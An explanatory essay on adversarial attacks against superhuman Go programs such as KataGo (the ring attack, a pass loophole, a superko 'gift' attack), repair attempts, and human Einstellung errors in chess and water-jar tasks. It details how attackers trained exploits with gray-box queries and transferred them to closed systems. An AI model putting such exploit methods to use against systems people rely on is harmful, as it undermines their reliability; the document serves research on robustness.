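# Are adversarial blind spots peculiar to neural networks, or do human experts share them?

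## What is an adversarial blind spot?

An adversarial blind spot is a systematic failure that an opponent can deliberately and repeatedly cause in an otherwise competent player or program. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game of territory and capture at which computers overtook the best human players about ten years ago. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting they rate as much stronger than any human player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, then played two games against the program that had beaten KataGo and won both, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

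People fail in similar ways. A chess master who sees a familiar way to win can overlook a shorter one (psychologists call this the Einstellung effect), and strong players sometimes fail to win from winning positions against opponents who know how to set traps. It is harder to say whether the similarity goes any deeper, and answering that requires defining some terms.

### Slips, errors and traps

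A tired Go professional who puts a stone on the wrong point has made a random error, and probably wouldn't repeat it if the game were replayed the next day. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of case does, as when a player misreads one corner shape all their life. This may do little harm if the shape is rare and nobody else knows about the misreading. It becomes a problem when an opponent knows about it and can make the shape appear.

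KataGo's developer published the Go program in 2019, and for years professionals and hobbyists practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody in that time exploited its tendency to misjudge large groups of stones joined in a ring, because such groups hardly ever arise when both sides play normally. Their attack made these groups appear in game after game. So whether an error counts as an adversarial blind spot depends partly on which opponents a system meets and what they can do.

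### Average case and worst case

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss a system suffers on case $x$, where a case might be a board position, a photograph or an opponent. Its average-case loss is the expectation over ordinary cases,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)],$$

where $D$ describes how often each case comes up. Its worst-case loss is the maximum over the set $A$ of cases an opponent may choose,

$$\max_{x\in A}\ell(x).$$

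Average loss depends on how often each case occurs, but worst-case loss does not. Suppose a program fails on one case in 10,000 and handles the rest perfectly. Each failure counts as a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.0001, and the worst-case loss is 1 if an opponent can reach the failing case. Retraining the program until it fails on one case in 100,000 cuts the average loss to 0.00001 but leaves the worst-case loss unchanged.

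Two results from Go show how much the measures can differ. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, as the news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He started each game with two extra stones, a head start of about 17 points according to the newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). According to the same article, Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Even with these advantages, he lost the first game badly, and observers had thought beforehand that a single win would be a success. Shin won by careful, conventional play, so the match measured something close to ordinary strength.

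The other result comes from a Go expert on the team of Wang and colleagues, who learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. He gave a strong KataGo-based bot nine extra stones and won. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The bot was an older version than the one Shin faced, and KataGo has since been trained against the attack, so the two handicaps aren't directly comparable. But no plausible difference between versions accounts for a gap of that size.

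Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that even the best programs collapse against someone who plays chaotically, as if they didn't know the game (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known this, but that is a guess.

### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, worst-case loss has an exact form. The game's value $v^*$ is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play. Fix a strategy $\sigma$ and let the opponent choose whatever reply $\tau$ hurts it most. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is the gap between the value and what $\sigma$ still guarantees:

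$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} v(\sigma,\tau).$$

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same number from the opponent's side, as the opponent's payoff from the best reply minus the opponent's game value. Other works average the gap over both players.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0, because a player who throws each shape a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Suppose instead that a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.10 a round. Always throwing rock would average 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always throwing scissors 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. Mixing the three cannot do better than the best of them, so the first player's exploitability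 is 0.10.

A tournament against random opponents would not reveal the weakness, since the player who favors rock breaks even there, and against opponents who mostly throw scissors the habit wins. The strategy that exploits it is itself very weak. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because anyone who throws scissors beats it every round. The Go results are circular in the same way, since champions lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the adversary, and the adversary loses to a novice. Playing soundly also doesn't automatically exploit bad habits. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a player who throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability only ties, on average, with someone who always throws rock.

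Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the best strategy against the Go program KataGo. Researchers instead train an attacker, whose win rate is a lower bound on how often the best strategy would win. A successful attack therefore proves that KataGo has a weakness, but a failed one is little evidence that it has none, because a better attacker might still win.

The measure is also crude for games of this kind. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first plays chess well. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to learn, for example how much training the attacker needs. That seems right, and it matters even more for people, who are all exploitable in the strict sense.

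### Enough Go and chess to follow the games

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty intersections next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes it from the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures enemy stones.

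Those rules determine whether a group of stones lives or dies. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. An attacker can capture a group with one eye by filling the liberties outside it and then playing into the eye, which is legal because that move captures. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, or "living" in the British Go Association's short rules, because the attacker would have to fill both eyes at once. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead even while it is still on the board, but it can escape by connecting to a living group or capturing some of the stones around it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Weaker players may start with handicap stones on the board.

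In chess, checkmate wins, and a player who has no legal move and is not in check gets a draw by stalemate, however far behind in material. Chess programs, or engines, give each position an evaluation, traditionally measured in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn. A forced mate overrides this scale. The evaluation describes what should happen if both sides continue well. It doesn't measure how hard the right moves are for a person to find, so a position that an engine scores as hopeless may be quite playable against a human opponent.

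### How the programs choose a move

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's program AlphaZero and combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning.

The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current board and walks down the tree, and wherever it is the program's turn to move it follows the move $c$ with the highest

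$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far beneath that move, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for it, $S$ is the number of positions in the tree at and below a given point, and $x$ is the position where the choice is made. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight goes to exploring. At the opponent's turns, the walk applies the same rule from the opponent's side. As more positions beneath a move are examined, its right-hand term shrinks and the search shifts towards moves it has examined less. Each walk adds one position to the tree, and Go programmers call the total the number of visits. The program then plays the move with the most visits, or picks one at random with a strong bias towards moves with more visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked was already superhuman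 at 128 visits; the 97.3% figure comes from games at 4,096.

The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself. The policy learns to imitate the result of the search, and the value function learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which produces better training data for the next round.

Because both players in a self-play game are trying to win, training tends to expose any exploit that is easy to stumble on, and the program learns to meet it. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy. But both players are copies of one program, so a kind of position that neither copy steers towards supplies almost no training data, and the network's outputs there can be badly wrong. The search corrects only some of these errors. It gives few visits to a good reply whose policy probability is near zero, and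 if the value is wrong throughout a whole family of positions, averaging over them gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

### What the attacker may see and do

A report that someone broke a system means little unless it includes how many queries the attacker could make, which outputs or internals were visible, and whether the victim could adapt. An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, while one with black-box access sees only outward behaviour, such as the moves on the board. Wang and colleagues had gray-box access, which falls between the two. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but they did not use the weights. Their victim was also frozen, meaning that it learned nothing from its losses while the attack was in training. Under these conditions, training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo's network.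 Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later put the share at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

How hard a blind spot is to exploit depends on what the attacker knows and whether the victim can adapt. In the limiting case, given by Tseng and colleagues, an attacker who has the victim's weights can copy it and win half the games with no training. Against the rock-lover, someone who knows the percentages can start throwing paper at once, while someone who can only watch needs about 200 rounds before the share of rock is two standard errors above a third. If the rock-lover notices and switches to scissors, the player throwing paper starts to lose.

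Human opponents sometimes notice that they are being exploited, and nobody can set a grandmaster in front of the same position a million times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Any comparison between people and networks has to account for that difference, because a weakness may look peculiar to networks partly because attackers can search for it only in networks. However, using an exploit can take far less access than finding it. The expert who gave away nine stones had learned the method from game records, and he beat a bot that his team had not built.

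### Three questions inside one

The question of whether adversarial blind spots are peculiar to neural networks combines three questions. The first is whether people and networks both have exploitable failures. They almost certainly do, since no person or program can currently play Go or chess perfectly, so a yes is not very informative. The second is whether the failures are alike in the resources an attacker needs (access, practice and computing), in severity and in persistence. Severity is how far the victim falls below its usual level, and persistence is whether the same trick, or a close variant, still works after the victim has had a chance to learn. A claim that networks are special would have to be established on this second question. The third is whether people and networks fail on the same cases.

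A program and a human reviewer can check each other only to the extent that their errors don't overlap. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of cases. If they are wrong on the same cases, the reviewer catches none of the program's errors. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together on 0.25% of cases. If they are never wrong on the same case, the reviewer catches every error the program makes. Each party's average-case and worst-case losses are the same in all three scenarios, and the cost and severity of the failures may be too.

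The reviewer doesn't need to be as strong as the program, either. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who would lose every ordinary game to KataGo can still find the correct defence to the known attacks "virtually 100% of the time". The defender can usually stop a ring attack by capturing the attacker's few stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring itself.

If a person and a program make different mistakes, one can check the other, but only if somebody knows at which move to listen to the amateur. An attacker also gets to pick the cases. A person and a program might disagree usefully on thousands of ordinary positions and still share the one mistake that an opponent looks for, so the relevant measure is how much their mistakes overlap under attack.

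## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Weak players steer the program into a kind of position that it misjudges and keep it there until it can no longer recover. Anyone can learn to do this once someone has found that kind of position. Wang and colleagues used an adversary program to find it.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It used only its own turns as training data, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

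The adversary's network started from random weights, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might only have become a slightly better KataGo. But a random network loses practically every game to a strong one, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions that the KataGo project had published, and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gave that network more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. The adversary could also learn something from the games it lost. It was trained with KataGo's method, in which a network also learns to predict things like which player will own each point on the board at the end, and a lost game supplies as much data on that as a won one.

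The main novelty is in the adversary's search. An ordinary self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's own network would predict KataGo's replies badly, because a network that has learned how to kill a group tends to predict that the opponent will save it. So whenever the search reaches one of KataGo's turns, the adversary queries KataGo's network for its move probabilities and draws a reply from them. The attack needs gray-box access to make these queries. The prediction is still rough, because it leaves out the search that KataGo does before it moves. The researchers also built an exact version that simulates KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Against opponents with up to 128 visits, it did no better than the rough version.

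The adversary also gained nothing from examining more than about 600 positions per move. It apparently wins through its choice of what to aim for, and searching further ahead adds little.

The first weakness the adversary found was that KataGo, when playing without search, passed before its territory was secure. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, an empty region counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, even stones that any human player would agree are dead. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed as if the game were over, the adversary passed too, and the adversary's corner outscored everything KataGo had surrounded. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way. Learning the strategy took 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo's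 network.

That could fairly be called a loophole in the rules. The researchers closed it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a test match. They ran the same attack again on the patched program, and after 2,223 GPU-days of computation it produced the ring attack, which does not depend on the scoring rules.

### The ring

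The adversary begins with a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a large ring, which the adversary meanwhile surrounds from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, a loss too large for KataGo to recover from.

KataGo's own estimates of its chance of winning are badly wrong in these games. They stay above 99% for most of the game, then collapse, often a single move before the capture. In some games they swing between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling on defeat. The adversary's estimates for the same games change slowly and are less confident.

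A program can often correct a bad initial evaluation by searching, and search does help KataGo somewhat. Against the unpatched network, the adversary's win rate falls from 97% when KataGo searches 4,096 visits per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But ten million visits take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, and are around a hundred times the search that the Go program ELF OpenGo used in tournament games against professionals. More search helps little as long as the ring is still on the board in nearly every position the search reaches.

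### Other programs, and a person

To test whether the adversary had merely memorised a sequence of moves that confuses only one network, Wang and colleagues played it against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win essentially no games against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

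A human attacker does not have that problem. The expert who gave away nine stones played the same top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without computer help, and won more than 90% of his games. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions a move. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Tseng and colleagues also list the Chinese program Golaxy.

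The attack works against other Go programs much better when a person plays it than when the program that discovered it does, because a person can adjust when an opponent replies unexpectedly. It also beats FineArt and Golaxy, closed systems whose networks outsiders cannot query. An attacker can therefore develop the attack on a program that is free to download and use it against a closed one.

### Three attempts at repair

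KataGo's developer, David Wu, was the first to try to fix the weakness. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even though that network examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move. It still won by using rings, but built them slightly differently.

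Tseng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, then attacked newer networks. By then Wu had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent, partly by adding ring positions that online players had found. An adapted ring attack still beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024, and by May the attack won just 3% of games. The team then trained an older ring attacker against the May network. It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May network, and the researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising.

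Perhaps Wu's retraining didn't go far enough. He wanted a strong Go program and didn't want to sacrifice ordinary strength to defend against a rare trick. Tseng and colleagues were willing to. They ran nine rounds in which a KataGo network trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. While the KataGo network trained, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The final network beat all the attackers it had trained against, though it still lost a few games in a hundred. But the last attacker, which had trained against this final network, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

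The team also trained a fresh attacker that had never played any of the intermediate networks. They started it from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered rings. It still found a ring attack, with a long thin ring and many stones left one move from capture, and won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had given some protection. But the hardened network also played worse than the KataGo network from before the nine rounds, which beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so extending the method to many more rounds would require a lot of computing.

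The third attempt changed the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes its output for a point on the board mainly from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, a single layer can combine information from every point. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A refitted ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

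The figures below are from Tseng and colleagues, who took those for the 2022 and May 2023 networks from the earlier work. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker with that used to train the victim. The attacker's total includes the training of every earlier attacker it was built from.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
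| KataGo, June 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | refitted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | refitted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | refitted ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final network after nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
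| Final network after nine rounds | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | refitted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% overstates how hard the transformer was to attack, because most of it comes from the victim's small size. The transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, a quarter of what the original adversary had already taken. Refitting the adversary took about 410 more, or 73% of the transformer's training. This is still a much higher share than for KataGo, but it is weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a large transformer would need.

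The repairs to the KataGo networks made attacks harder but not impractical. Each repaired program stopped the attacks it had trained on but failed against a new one, usually another ring. Tseng and colleagues report that human players find the differences between these rings subtle and all of the rings about equally easy to defend against. So none of the repaired programs was what the team calls human-robust, meaning that it never fails where an ordinarily skilled person would reliably do much better. The effort needed to train these attacks cannot alone show that people would resist attacks for longer, since nobody can train against a frozen copy of a person.

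### The gift attack

One attack in the table does not involve rings. Hoping to find a new weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against the December 2023 network, starting from a version of the attacker saved before it had discovered rings. The attacker found one involving superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

The attacker arranges its stones so that KataGo plays a move that lets the attacker capture two of KataGo's stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back immediately, but here that would repeat an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. In one game from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of annotated games, play looks normal for more than 100 moves and KataGo takes an early lead before this happens.

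KataGo gains nothing in exchange for its two stones. The move would be pointless even without the superko rule, and the network has an input that marks which moves superko currently forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team estimates this network becomes superhuman.

This weakness is shallower than the ring, however. The attack's win rate drops quickly when KataGo searches more, presumably because the disaster comes only a few moves after the gift, so a longer search finds it. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. But this was the third distinct weakness that the same basic method had found, after the premature pass and the ring, so there is very likely a fourth.

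### Why do the networks misjudge rings?

In a post quoted in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that a network learns to judge whether a group is safe by something like the following procedure. It starts anywhere in the group, follows the group in every direction while counting eyes and liberties, and stops where the group ends. This works on ordinary groups, but a ring has no end, so the procedure keeps going around it and counts the same liberties again.

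Suppose a ring has four liberties and the enemy stones racing to capture it have six. The ring will lose, because its owner needs six moves to capture and the enemy needs only four. But a program that counts liberties by going once around the ring in each direction would count each one twice and get eight, so it would treat the ring as safe and play elsewhere. Wu calls this account an oversimplification and notes that the networks correctly handle the small loop of stones around an ordinary eye. Still, it would explain why KataGo is so confident until the last moment, and why cutting the ring at one point should be enough to correct its evaluation.

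Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate sets of activations covering the whole board) differed sharply. The researchers then gave the complete ring to a KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. Its activations differed from the original network's in the same channels, and the differences were similar to those produced by breaking the ring.

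That fits Wu's explanation quite well. Training on rings seems to have made the network treat a closed ring more like an open chain, for which the usual counting is correct. The comparison also shows that the unrepaired network represents the difference between the two somewhere, so the problem may be how it uses that information. But the comparison doesn't show what the channels compute, and a different kind of wrong rule could produce the same results.

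Wu describes a different faulty rule in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players learn that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail for a ring-shaped group, because two eyes that look false may both be real and keep it alive. A network using that rule would underestimate how safe rings are, while one that counts liberties twice would overestimate it. The networks may well make both mistakes in different positions. Wu says people are "not entirely sure" why the mistakes occur.

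Convolution cannot be the only reason so many different programs learned such rules, because a transformer, which lacks the convolutional design, also misjudged rings in an experiment, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. Convolution was an obvious possible cause because these programs all used it, and a network that processes the board in small patches might fail to detect that a group closes on itself. But KataGo was vulnerable even though Wu had given it extra components that gather information from the whole board within one layer. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

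Architecture may still affect how bad the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet. They took 24 openings from the original adversary's games, each with a ring already on the board, and had the adversary play 30 games from each. It beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of the games and ResTNet in 23.9%. This is a large improvement, but the adversary was not retrained against ResTNet. KataGo's retrained networks did even better against the original adversary, but lost to an adversary retrained against them.

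The remaining possible cause is the training data. Rings hardly ever arise in self-play, so a rule that fails on them does the network almost no harm in training. Wu estimates that the naive counting rule works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. He has seen the same problem with a position that involves no ring. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, centres on a huge string of stones that the opponent could capture immediately but must not. He told Go Magic that normally trained Go programs are "basically hopeless" at it, since a string like that is lost in ordinary games. After he trained KataGo for a week on games that all began from the problem, it reproduced most of the analysis people had built up over the years and found some good moves they had missed.

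Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot, but the ResTNet experiment suggests a wider explanation. Both of its Go networks for the full-size board learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one was still thoroughly vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so it looks as though any source of normal games will leave this blind spot. The networks were fairly small, however, so some of their losses may be due to general weakness.

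Missing data explains why the mistake arose, but not why it was so hard to remove. Over nine rounds, the hardened network played many games in which the result depended on handling a ring correctly, yet it was still vulnerable to rings of a slightly different shape. A player who understood why a ring is in danger would not need to learn each shape separately. In the interview, Wu contrasts this with people, who can also misjudge a ring at first but usually pick up the idea after a few examples. The networks apparently learn rings case by case, and there are far too many cases. The outcome can depend on the size of the ring, the size and number of its eyes, how many liberties each group has and shares with the others, whether a third or fourth group is involved in the race, and how all these factors combine.

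Most likely, then, the networks learn a shortcut for judging groups from normal games, the shortcut fails on rings, and additional examples patch it without replacing it. Only the last of these claims is based on direct experiments with several networks. The exact form of the shortcut is still a guess.

### Where things stood in 2026

KataGo has kept improving. The project announced very strong new networks on its training site in March and April 2026. Around August, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in a notice titled *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo had released networks based on transformers, and promised "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Neither the site nor the notice gives results against ring attacks.

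The site's ratings don't show how KataGo's transformers would fare against an opponent who builds rings, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which seldom build rings against one another. Shin Jin-seo's July match doesn't show this either. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he did it with conventional play. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues broke was a small network with no ring positions in its training, so it is a poor guide to how KataGo's would fare.

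In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". A casual attacker who copies an old game record will probably fail against a current network, but someone who can train a new attacking program, or who patiently tries unusual rings, may succeed. Given the results up to 2024, this is the safer expectation, but confirming it would require testing the 2026 networks.

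In August 2026, Ke Jie advised playing chaotically. According to 三言财经, he explained that researchers had pitted very weak programs against the strongest ones, and that people then found they could do the same by pretending to be idiots. The program follows along passively and slowly gets worn down, so a person can give it nine stones and still win. He stressed that this comes from finding a bug, not from real strength. He thinks it works because the program doesn't know what its opponent is doing.

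Most of this matches the published work, including the nine stones, a detail he may have taken from it. He is not reported to have mentioned any game of his own. The part about chaos is misleading. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted strategies against KataGo, and none worked well once they had closed the passing loophole. The adversary's play looks senseless to a professional, but a player who plays senselessly without building the ring will lose to KataGo.

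## When does an expert's knowledge hide a better answer?

An expert's knowledge hides a better answer mostly when it supplies another answer that works. An expert who has found one good solution usually searches only briefly for a better one, and tends to search in the wrong place. Once the familiar solution visibly fails, experts nearly always drop it. Psychologists call the tendency to reuse a familiar method a set effect. The Einstellung effect is the kind in which the familiar method works but hides a better one.

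Researchers had to guess from KataGo's failure which shortcut the network had learned. With people, psychologists can teach a shortcut in a few minutes and then compare those who learned it with others who never did.

### The water jars

Abraham Luchins, an American psychologist, published the standard experiment in 1942. Participants have three unmarked jars of known size and as much water as they like, and must measure out a given amount. Suppose that jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then pour off enough to fill C twice:

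$$B - A - 2C = 127 - 21 - 6 = 100.$$

Participants first solved five problems that all follow this rule. Then they got problems with two solutions. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the rule still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. The rule fails on the last problem. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, it gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works.

*Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after five practice problems that required a longer method, more than 80% of Luchins's participants missed a short subtraction when both methods worked. Then 64% failed a problem that only the subtraction solved, compared with 5% of a control group that skipped the practice problems.

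Robert Shulman, then a psychology student at McGill University, raised a good objection in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951). In the problems with two solutions, a practised person can apply the long method in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut might well take longer. A habit that saves time on average is worth keeping even if it sometimes misses a shorter route. But this doesn't explain the last problem, where the habit gives a wrong answer and many of the trained participants said there was no solution.

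A later experiment found a milder effect. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 training problems. Of the untrained students, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it. A single training problem cut this to 22%, and ten cut it to zero. It took much more practice before students began to fail the last problem. Everyone who had done five or ten training problems still solved it, as did 75% of those who had done 20 and 43% of those who had done 40. Each group had only about 14 students, so the percentages are rough. Still, people seem to start preferring a method almost at once, and to become unable to find another only after a lot of repetition.

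Pressure makes the effect worse. When Luchins gave 98 schoolchildren a speed test and told them it would affect their grades, only three solved the last problem, compared with 42% of children under ordinary conditions. Warnings help somewhat. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind", over half switched to the short method. Training may help too. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) found that people who had taken a mindfulness course stuck to the long method less than people still waiting to take it.

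### Two ways to give mate

The people in the jar experiments had practised their method for a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet wanted to know whether the same thing happens to people with years of training in the task itself, so they replaced the jars with chess. (Researchers have since carried the design over to language models.)

In a smothered mate, the king's own pieces block its escape while a knight gives mate. The attacker usually sacrifices the queen first, to force a defending piece onto the king's last free square. Chess players learn this pattern early and remember it, so the experimenters did not need to train anyone. They composed a position in which White can give a smothered mate in five moves, or a less familiar mate in three by bringing the queen up beside the king. They asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win, with no time limit.

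Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square. The change ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move mate intact. Another 24 players, weaker than the others, saw only this second version.

| Players | Average rating | Found the three-move mate, smothered mate possible | Found it, smothered mate impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
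| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested as a group | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested as a group | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested as a group | 0% |

The masters in the first version did about as well as class B players in the second, and the international masters did a little worse than class A players. On this measure, a familiar mate lowered a strong player's performance by about 600 rating points. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points below their opponent should score about 3%.

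The groups were small, and comparing candidate masters with class C players tells us little because both scored zero, the lowest possible score. A second experiment, which asked players for the best move in four more ordinary positions, supports the 600-point figure better. Grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time when the familiar move was available, against 91% for class A players when it wasn't. The corresponding figures were 69% for masters and 66% for class B players, and 35% for candidate masters and 47% for class C players. But in a fifth, easier position, all the experts found the best move. So the size of the effect depends on how hard the better move is to find, and 600 points is only a typical value for positions like these.

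Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked them to predict the results. On average, they guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but none did. The players who missed it were surprised. One insisted that it must be a different position because he would have noticed such a simple solution (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014).

Fooling a chess player with the smothered mate takes little effort. The composer of the position needs only a general idea of what chess players learn, not access to the victim, and the same position works on strangers. The attack on KataGo took thousands of GPU-days and millions of queries to the network. However, the composer can put the pieces anywhere, while the Go adversary had to build its ring from an empty board against an opponent trying to win. (Some chess players are good at steering a real game towards an opponent's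 likely mistakes, but that takes separate skills.) The chess player's mistake also does much less damage, because a player who misses the mate in three still wins with the mate in five, whereas KataGo loses the game.

### Where the players looked

All the players who missed the shorter mate said, while thinking aloud, that they were checking for something quicker than the smothered mate. They searched for a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as the players who found the shorter mate. Nobody in either group searched for long, even though they had unlimited time.

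Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters to see what happens in those few seconds. Players who could see the smothered mate kept looking at the squares it involves, even while they said they were looking for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares that matter for the shorter mate. A second group saw the version without the smothered mate. These players at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets of squares, then turned to those for the shorter mate shortly before announcing the answer, according to a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*.

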